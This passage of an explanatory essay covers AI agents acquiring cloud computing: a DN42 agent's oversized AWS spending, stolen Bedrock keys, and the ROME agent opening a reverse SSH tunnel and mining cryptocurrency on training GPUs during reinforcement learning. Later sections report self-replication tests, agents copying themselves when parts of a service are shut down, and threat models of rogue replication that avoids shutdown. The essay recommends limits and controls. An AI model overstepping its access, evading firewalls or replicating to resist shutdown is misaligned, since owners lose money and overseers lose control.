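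20 ÷ 8 × 3,600 seconds × $0.09 = $810 an hour

and eight hours of it would cost as much as the whole bill. It is unlikely that the agent kept up anything like that speed, since the small servers at the other end could not have received so much data. But even a tenth of it for a day would come to $1,944. Without the itemised bill, it's impossible to say how much each of these contributed.

Other members of DN42 may have increased the cost on purpose. Lan Tian describes their dealings with the agent under headings such as "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" (egress is data that leaves AWS). None of them had the operator's AWS key, but an agent that reads messages from strangers and can spend money gives those strangers some influence over the bill.

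### Which checks let the servers through?

The agent's first five servers needed 48 vCPUs each, or 240 in total. If they all ran in one region, the account's quota there was at least 240. Adding a second full copy in the same region would have raised the total to 480, and 78 servers would have needed 3,744. InfoQ doesn't report the quota, but it was evidently far higher than a hobbyist needs. Either AWS had raised it or the account already had a history of larger use. An account with a quota of 64 vCPUs, the figure in one of AWS's examples, could have run only one of these servers.

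The key had unrestricted rights to provision. A rule like the organisation-wide "Deny" described earlier, which blocked every server except a t2.micro, would have stopped all five. The key's only restriction was its expiry date, which was a poor substitute for a spending limit. If the agent had kept spending at the same rate for a week, the bill would have been about $45,700.

A limit on server size also restrains spending, even when an agent can launch as many servers as its quota allows. With a quota of 240 vCPUs and permission to use only one-vCPU servers, the agent could have started 240 servers. At a hypothetical 1 cent an hour each, they would have cost $58 a day.

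The old approvers would have caught this purchase in more than one way. Someone who knew networks would have seen that faster scanning made little sense. DN42's newer addresses come from a block called fd00::/8, which contains 2¹²⁰ addresses, and Lan Tian's post includes a calculation of how long it would take to scan. An agent sending one 60-byte message to each address at 20 gigabits per second would send about 42 million messages a second and finish in roughly 10²¹ years. A scan is practical only if limited to addresses likely to be in use, and a cheap server can do that.

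The story warrants some caution. One DN42 member suspected a scam at the time because the first message didn't read like an agent's, and InfoQ doesn't quote any confirmation from AWS. The operator's side is known mainly from chat messages that Lan Tian saved. In one of them, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen a smaller server, but the operator would still have been relying on its choice. DN42's members decided to ban the agent and admit only real people.

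### Stolen keys

InfoQ treats the DN42 bill and a $14,000 bill at a three-person agency as examples of one pattern. Billing data arrived late in both cases, but the causes were different. The DN42 operator wanted a scan and had given the agent a key to carry it out, so the purchase was authorised, though its size was a mistake. At the agency, thieves copied access keys from one of its servers and used them.

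The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. According to Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, the agency had been experimenting with a chatbot on Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models. The chatbot used Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and the agency expected to pay less than $100. But its keys allowed full access to Bedrock, and since 2025 AWS had made all the models available by default. The thieves spent $14,000 on Anthropic's Claude models in one day.

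Thieves who want to mine cryptocurrency have to launch servers first, so a quota or a rule on server types might stop them. Thieves with access to AI models can start using or reselling them immediately. A ban on large servers would have prevented the DN42 launch, but it would not have protected the agency, because the thieves in that case didn't start any servers.

Temporary credentials would have helped the agency, though perhaps not enough. At $14,000 a day, a thief could still spend $3,500 with a token that lasts six hours, and could fetch a new token if they kept access to the server. Limiting the agency's keys to Haiku, the only model the chatbot needed, would have helped more.

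### ROME and the diverted GPUs

An agent can also do something its owner never wanted while using the right credentials on machines its owner meant it to have. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, reports a case of this during the training of ROME, an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which ROME attempted tasks by writing and running code in isolated environments called sandboxes, and the training software adjusted the model to make successful behaviour more likely.

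Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers where a team was training an AI agent, and the team traced them to the agent's own actions. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals in different training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its records of the model's activity. The suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code, and the logs recorded the agent starting the actions that caused it.

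In one case the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside computer. The server starts this kind of connection, and the outside computer can then send commands back through it. Many firewalls block connections that start outside but allow those that start inside, so such a tunnel can get around them. The team also found that GPUs assigned to training were mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks required neither.

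The agent used GPUs that the team had already provisioned for a legitimate purpose, so it made no launch request, used no extra quota and triggered no payment check. Even a manager who carefully reviewed each server would have approved these GPUs. The firewall could detect the problem because the mining and the tunnel communicated with the outside world. It would not have detected a long calculation that wasted the same GPUs but sent nothing over the network.

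The evidence that the agent caused the traffic is fairly good, since the timing matched across several runs and the logs recorded the commands. The paper also calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, which is less well supported, because an instrumental action serves some other goal and the paper doesn't identify one that mining would have served. It gives no figures for the GPU time lost and doesn't mention where the proceeds went.

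The sandboxes were supposed to prevent this. ROCK, the team's system for running them, limits each sandbox's network access, but traffic still got out. The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent meets a security trap during an ordinary task and takes the safe course. This training may make such behaviour rarer, but an owner who wants to rule out mining also has to block the connections it needs.

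### The case for delegation

Despite these risks, the main reason to give an agent cloud credentials is to save time. An agent can write a small application in minutes, but its user then has to open accounts, enter card details and copy credentials between websites. If each account takes ten minutes, the eight providers in Stripe's subscription project would take 80. Spenser Skates, who runs the analytics company Amplitude, calls this "the last manual bottleneck" in a comment that Stripe published. Amplitude, Stripe and Cloudflare all gain customers when the bottleneck is removed, but anyone who has set up such an application will recognise the problem.

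Delegating through a proper channel can also be safer, because without one a user in a hurry may paste a card number or an administrator's key into the conversation with the agent. Stripe's payment token is safer than a card number because it has a limit. A new account is safer than the company's main one because a mistake in it can't delete the company's customer records. Stripe also claims that changes made through Projects are "auditable and repeatable", whereas few people record the changes they make by hand on a provider's website.

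People who couldn't set up a server themselves benefit most from delegating the job to an agent, but they also face some of the greatest risks. The baker can now have a website without hiring anyone, but if her agent picks a machine a hundred times bigger than she needs, she is unlikely to notice before the bill arrives. An experienced engineer would save less time by delegating, but can read the agent's template. The people who benefit most therefore need limits that work without their attention, which is a good argument for defaults like Stripe's.

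Schmidt recommends that companies set up guardrails before giving agents autonomy, and InfoQ turns this into a fairly cheap plan. Each agent gets its own AWS account, temporary credentials, and access only to the AI models it needs. A service control policy blocks large servers. The company also sets up an alert for every call that launches servers, creates a CloudFormation stack, or uses an AI model. CloudTrail records these calls within minutes, well before the billing data updates. If an application uses AI models constantly, the model-use alert would need a threshold, or nobody would read the alerts.

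The agent must not be able to change these limits. An ordinary script usually stops or retries when a request is refused, but an agent may look for another way to finish its task, such as using a different region or server type, or requesting a higher quota. The company should therefore deny the agent's role permission to change quotas, policies and budgets, and should block the regions the agent doesn't need. If the agent then needs a larger server, it has to ask a person.

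## Could an AI system rent computing capacity with no person behind the account?

The DN42 agent spent its operator's money, and ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that its developers had provisioned. In both cases an owner could end the trouble by cancelling a key or switching off a machine. There seems to be no publicly documented case of an AI system renting computing capacity for itself, with its own money and nobody behind the account. To do so, it would need:

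- money, and a way to earn more
- an account with a provider, or with a marketplace that finds one
- a means of payment that the provider accepts
- a copy of its own model and a server big enough to run it
- month after month of payments, during which the provider doesn't suspend the account.

To run itself on rented servers, an AI system would need a copy of its own model, which rules out many of the best-known systems for now. A model's weights are the billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody can run the model without them. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret and sell access through an API. An agent built on such a model can launch a server on AWS, but the model stays on machines its developer controls, and the developer can cut the agent off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An AI system that ran itself on rented servers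 would therefore probably use an open-weight model, unless somebody had stolen the weights of a secret one.

An account can also lose the person behind it gradually. Somebody could give an agent an account, a wallet and some paid work, and then lose interest or die. Their name would stay on the account, and the agent could keep using it as long as it paid the bills. The person or their estate would still be legally responsible, but nobody would be supervising the agent.

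### Who owns an agent's wallet?

Banks open accounts for people and companies, not for software, so some firms that want AI agents to make purchases use cryptocurrency. A cryptocurrency wallet holds the secret keys that authorise payments. These agents mostly pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar.

AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced AgentCore payments, a service that lets AI agents pay for online resources. It uses the x402 protocol, named after 402, the code a web server sends when payment is required. Suppose an agent requests a page of market data that costs two cents. The seller's server replies with code 402 and the price. AWS's software authenticates the wallet, pays in stablecoin and sends the seller proof of payment, and the seller releases the data. The developer sets a spending limit for each session, which AWS's software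 enforces regardless of the model's output.

The user owns the money in such a wallet. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* reports that the user funds the wallet by card or with USDC, a dollar stablecoin, and then authorises the agent to spend from it. The agent never handles the wallet's credentials, because AWS uses short-lived tokens to instruct the wallet company. An AWS blog post, copied in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, recommends that an agent see only "a permission to spend from a user-owned wallet". Stripe's payment token gives an agent a similar standing permission.

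A program can, however, create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing anyone identification, because this only requires generating a secret key. The network accepts any payment with a valid signature, so a program that had the only copy of the key would control the money. It very probably wouldn't own it, since the law generally treats software as property and not as a person who can hold property or sign a contract. The coins would belong to whoever deployed the program, or to whoever it had taken them from. Companies can also intervene. Circle, for example, can freeze the USDC it issues at a particular address.

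Some computing markets accept cryptocurrency. On Akash Network, for example, server owners bid to run a customer's job, and the customer pays from a deposit until the job finishes or the money runs out. A seller that takes cryptocurrency can't rely on a bank's check of the cardholder, as AWS partly does, but it can still run its own checks. Sanctions law applies to an American seller whatever currency it accepts. The export rule of November 2026 would rarely matter here, because its threshold is far above a single server.

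### What would a month's rent cost?

The rent depends mostly on how much GPU memory the model needs. If each parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) takes one byte, a model needs about one gigabyte for every billion parameters, plus some working memory.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the hardware used to run several open-weight models. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, ran on one A100 chip, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, with 122 billion, ran on two H100s with 160 GB of memory in total. The largest open-weight models released in 2025 had about a trillion parameters. A model that size needs roughly 1,000 GB of memory, which is too much for a server with eight H100s but fits comfortably on one with eight B300s. Faisal reported that a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in November 2026. The other two prices below are hypothetical.

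| Model size | Chips | Price per chip-hour | Rent for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 A100 | $2 | $1,440 |
| 122 billion parameters | 2 H100s | $4 | $5,760 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 8 B300s | $7.19 | $41,414 |

The largest server costs 96 cents a minute. AgentCore payments are typically under $1, according to Verdict, so a seller that charged by the minute could rent it out through payments of the size the service already handles. An AI system on its own would have more trouble earning the $1,380 a day needed to rent it.

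A server like this can handle many conversations at once, so the system could take on a lot of work. But anyone else can download the same weights, rent the same server and offer the same services, and competition should push the price down towards the cost of the server. An ordinary company would also have the advantage of a bank account, a reputation and the ability to sign contracts. If the system earned $1,500 a day, it would have $120 left after paying the rent, and a 10 percent rise in the rent would put it out of business. Fraud might pay better, but victims complain to banks and the police, and a provider that traces the fraud to an account can close it.

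A system that reliably earned more than its rent could afford a second server, and then a third. With hourly billing, it wouldn't need to save a month's rent first. Its growth would depend on how much paid work it could find and how long it went unnoticed.

### What have tests of self-replication found?

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up a working copy on another machine. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives results from RepliBench, a set of tests the institute published in 2025. RepliBench breaks replication into stages: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing capacity, getting a copy to run on it, and keeping that copy running. In one task, the model has to buy computing capacity from a cloud provider, and in another, it has to pass a financial service's identity checks.

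Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, according to Air and colleagues. A model gets credit for a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, so a model with a 6.7 percent chance of success on each attempt would get credit about half the time (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Failed attempts do no harm when the task is to write a program, but a real provider that had turned down nine suspicious applications would probably examine the tenth much more closely.

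The institute has tracked 11 of the 20 groups over time. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing capacity, and worse at setting up a copy and keeping access to the machine.

The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless considered it unlikely that the models would succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified versions of the real actions, and the institute wrote in a shorter summary that the progress had appeared "only in controlled, simplified environments". In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete every stage in order without being detected. If it had an independent 60 percent chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). A simplified purchase also doesn't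 test what would happen if a fraud team asked the account's owner for documents three weeks later.

Models have since improved at the later stages. In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that agents had broken into deliberately vulnerable test computers and installed working copies of open-weight models on them. Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights successfully in 33 percent of the attempts it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, although it installed a Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. The researchers had provisioned every machine themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could rent one. It suggests that an AI system that couldn't pay might take over other people's servers instead. The owners would still be paying for those servers, so they would have a good reason to investigate when the servers stopped doing their work.

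Other tests examine whether models copy themselves without being told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents must keep an AI service running as demand changes. In a newer version, an automated process keeps shutting down parts of the service to free up resources, and the researchers watch whether the agent copies itself in response. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested, when given access to a Kubernetes cluster, tried to replicate under such pressures.

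These results are weak evidence that the models wanted to survive, because adding copies is the normal way to keep a busy service running, and Kubernetes does it automatically. They matter more as a warning about permissions, since an agent that can start copies may well do so when its task gets difficult. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* ranks agents that ignore quotas or instructions not to spread as the greatest concern, and such behavior would be a much clearer sign of trouble.

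Researchers disagree about whether any model has replicated spontaneously. The institute had seen no evidence of it by late 2025. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, claim that current systems have already replicated "without explicit prompting" and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by breaking into computers. For the first claim they cite an experiment that gave the model direct access to the target machine. Even without the word "replicate" in the instructions, a researcher can set up a situation where copying is the obvious thing to do. For the second claim they cite Air and colleagues, who had instructed the agents to break in and make the copies. The institute's statement is the better guide to what models did of their own accord up to late 2025, though it can't rule out later cases.

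### Who decides which models get copied?

Some people conclude that AI systems won't evolve as organisms do, because organisms reproduce without anyone's permission, whereas humans decide which AI models to copy and run. Whether this is reassuring depends on what those humans actually decide.

Suppose a company runs four copies of an open-weight model for its customers and needs more when demand rises. Someone at the company could approve the fifth copy before it starts, or could grant standing permission by setting a maximum of ten and letting Kubernetes add copies as needed. They could later withdraw that permission by lowering the maximum to zero or cancelling the key that the software uses.

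With auto scaling, hardly anyone approves each copy of a model before it runs, so the argument is false if it means that a person considers every copy.

Standing permission also leaves some choices to software. If the company offers two models and customers send one of them three times as many requests, Kubernetes will run about three times as many copies of it. No one at the company has to decide that one model deserves more servers, because the customers have unknowingly made that choice through their requests. If those customers are agents that pick a model from a catalogue, there may be no person making the choice, either at the company or among its customers.

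### Would natural selection make AI systems selfish?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that evolution will shape AI systems even while people are developing them. Natural selection needs only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new versions from old ones, and companies use more copies of the agents that work best.

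Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish agents, meaning agents whose behaviour spreads their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. An agent that will break a rule when nobody is looking has more options than one that never will, so it may do better work and its users may run more copies of it.

He also refers to the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring inherit the trait exactly, it reduces to

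change in average = covariance of trait and number of copies ÷ average number of copies

Suppose a company runs 10 agents that ask before they launch an expensive server and 10 that don't. The agents that don't ask finish sooner, so the company runs 12 of them in the next round and keeps the number that ask at 10. The share that don't ask rises from 50 to about 54.5 percent. If each round follows the same pattern, that share reaches about 86 percent after ten rounds, even though nobody at the company wanted agents that launch servers without asking.

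If the company instead preferred agents that ask, and ran 12 of them for every 10, the other kind would shrink to 14 percent by the same calculation. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so meeting them isn't enough to show that selection will produce selfish agents.

Boudry and Friederich base their reply in *The Selfish Machine?* on this point, comparing AI systems with domesticated animals. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and a dog that attacks people may not live to breed. This selection meets Lewontin's conditions but produces the opposite of selfishness. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. An animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates, and an AI system would go feral if it copied itself without human supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing for money and computing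 time could be very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to kill.

Boudry and Friederich don't require a person to approve every copy, just as a breeder who chooses two dogs to mate doesn't approve each puppy. They ask that decisions about copying follow principles that people have planned. A standing permission can meet that requirement as long as somebody sets sensible limits and can withdraw it. Most cloud customers have the tools to do this, including roles, quotas and maximums, but they don't always use them well, as the DN42 operator found.

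Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding, and argues that people's choices are often not really free, because a company that insists on cautious agents may lose business to one that doesn't. The history of server approval partly supports him, since companies stopped approving each server largely because it was slow. But they kept quotas and permission policies, which take almost no time once set up. So competition seems to have removed mainly the controls that slowed companies down. That gives some reason to hope that companies will keep limits on AI agents too, provided the limits don't slow them down much.

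### How central does the control have to be?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). In their "breeder" scenarios, people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments that nobody controls. They think AI development is moving towards the second. They object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control, when anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread.

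Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people acting separately is still deliberate breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central plan, each selecting for different traits according to their tastes. A criminal who adapts a model for fraud is also choosing traits that a person wants, so the harm comes from the criminal's intentions rather than from blind evolution.

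People keep control of the AI agents they copy as long as they can stop their own copies. Cloud accounts mostly allow this, because either the owner or the provider can switch off the servers. Control is weakest when the owner has stopped paying attention to the account. The agent would then run for as long as it earned enough to pay for its servers, without anyone having decided whether it should continue.

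Müller and his colleagues want much stricter control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that the reproduction of AI systems remain under centralised human control, which has to be "absolute and complete". Cloud computing has nothing close to this, because no central body knows what is running on the world's rented servers, and providers often don't know their resellers' customers. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Governments could perhaps centrally control the few sites that can train the largest models, but a trillion-parameter model can run on one server.

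The two sides also disagree about how reliable a breeder's judgement is. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people can only judge a complex AI system by its behaviour, and so may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Arithmetic supports them, since a system that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks will pass a test of 1,000 tasks 99 percent of the time. Auto scaling might then start hundreds of copies. Selecting for good behaviour works best on frequent faults, so being able to stop the copies afterwards matters more for rare ones.

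### Does a perfect copy evolve?

An AI system that copied itself from server to server would not necessarily evolve, because selection needs variation and a computer can copy a file of weights without error. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) makes this point, and counts agents copying their own weights as self-replication but not Darwinian evolution. Its experiments study inheritance with variation by testing whether tiny models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, can write out the program and training material that produce their offspring. These models are far smaller than those an agent would need to earn money for its own computing.

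Besides its weights, an agent has instructions, saved notes and tools, and many agents can edit these while they work. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should look for variation and inheritance in prompts, memories and tools as well as in the model. Two copies with identical weights could keep different notes on which customers pay and which providers ask few questions, and pass those notes on to later copies. The copy with better notes might last longer. Such inheritance could change behaviour within days, though perhaps not very deeply, because the weights would still limit what each copy could do.

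An AI system could also seek more servers without having evolved to do so. Many writers on AI risk expect capable systems to seek resources and avoid being switched off because both help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls the assumptions behind this idea contested and finds natural selection a better-proven source of selfishness. Even if he is right, an agent with an ordinary goal and a generous budget might rent far too many servers, as the DN42 agent did.

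### Can people still withdraw permission?

In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents acquire money and computing capacity, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. According to Pulse Augur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of such agents. METR nevertheless gave a specific test threshold for this threat lower priority than tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

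AI companies have also given replication less weight. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once listed it among the thresholds for stricter safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

METR's scenario depends on whether anyone can withdraw permission later, not on who approved the first copy. A cloud provider can suspend an account almost at once, as Google did with Railway, but it first has to identify the right one, and it has little reason to investigate an account if the bills are paid and its servers aren't used for attacks.

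Some controls would work less well on an account with no person behind it, because no owner would read a budget alert or worry about a strange bill. But if the provider asked for documents, the AI system would have no genuine ones to send, and no person could argue with support staff.

Suspensions could also leave behind the systems that are hardest to detect. Suppose 100 rogue systems are running, of which 90 are easy to detect and 10 are hard. A provider's sweep removes 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, leaving 9 of each. A second sweep leaves about one easy system and eight hard ones. Müller and colleagues compare this to the way antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The sweeps still cut the total from 100 to about 9, but this helps only if the survivors don't copy themselves faster than the provider removes them.

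Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases them. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe, and adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He acknowledges in a footnote that humans are an awkward exception, because our ancestors drove several large animals to extinction. He replies that feral AI systems would face competition from well-behaved ones. This is plausible if the well-behaved systems are at least as capable and have more computing power, and at present the owners of well-behaved systems can pay for far more of it.

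Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence even if no AI system escapes. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI systems take over more of that work, a long series of sensible decisions to delegate could erode people's influence. The AI systems might do all of this work on properly owned accounts, within limits that a person had set.

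Their argument depends on whether people can withdraw permission in practice. A company whose customer service, accounts and software all depend on AI agents may have the right to switch them off but be unable to do so without closing the business. Railway's customers experienced some of this dependence when Google suspended Railway's account. Provisioning records can't establish how far such dependence will go, but they do show how a control can remain formally available after people can no longer use it without serious disruption. A company can preserve its ability to switch its agents off by practising, for example by going a day without them to see whether the staff can manage.

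Rana and Singh propose firmer limits. Developers of high-impact agents would have to ensure "no autonomous cloud acquisition", test that shutdown works, and release only signed versions that they can revoke. Read literally, the first limit would forbid an agent from buying even a five-dollar server under a budget its owner had approved. A more sensible rule would forbid purchases on an account that no identifiable person or company can close. Revocation is practical on a developer's own service, where the developer can refuse to run withdrawn versions. It offers much less protection with open-weight models, because someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the revocation check.
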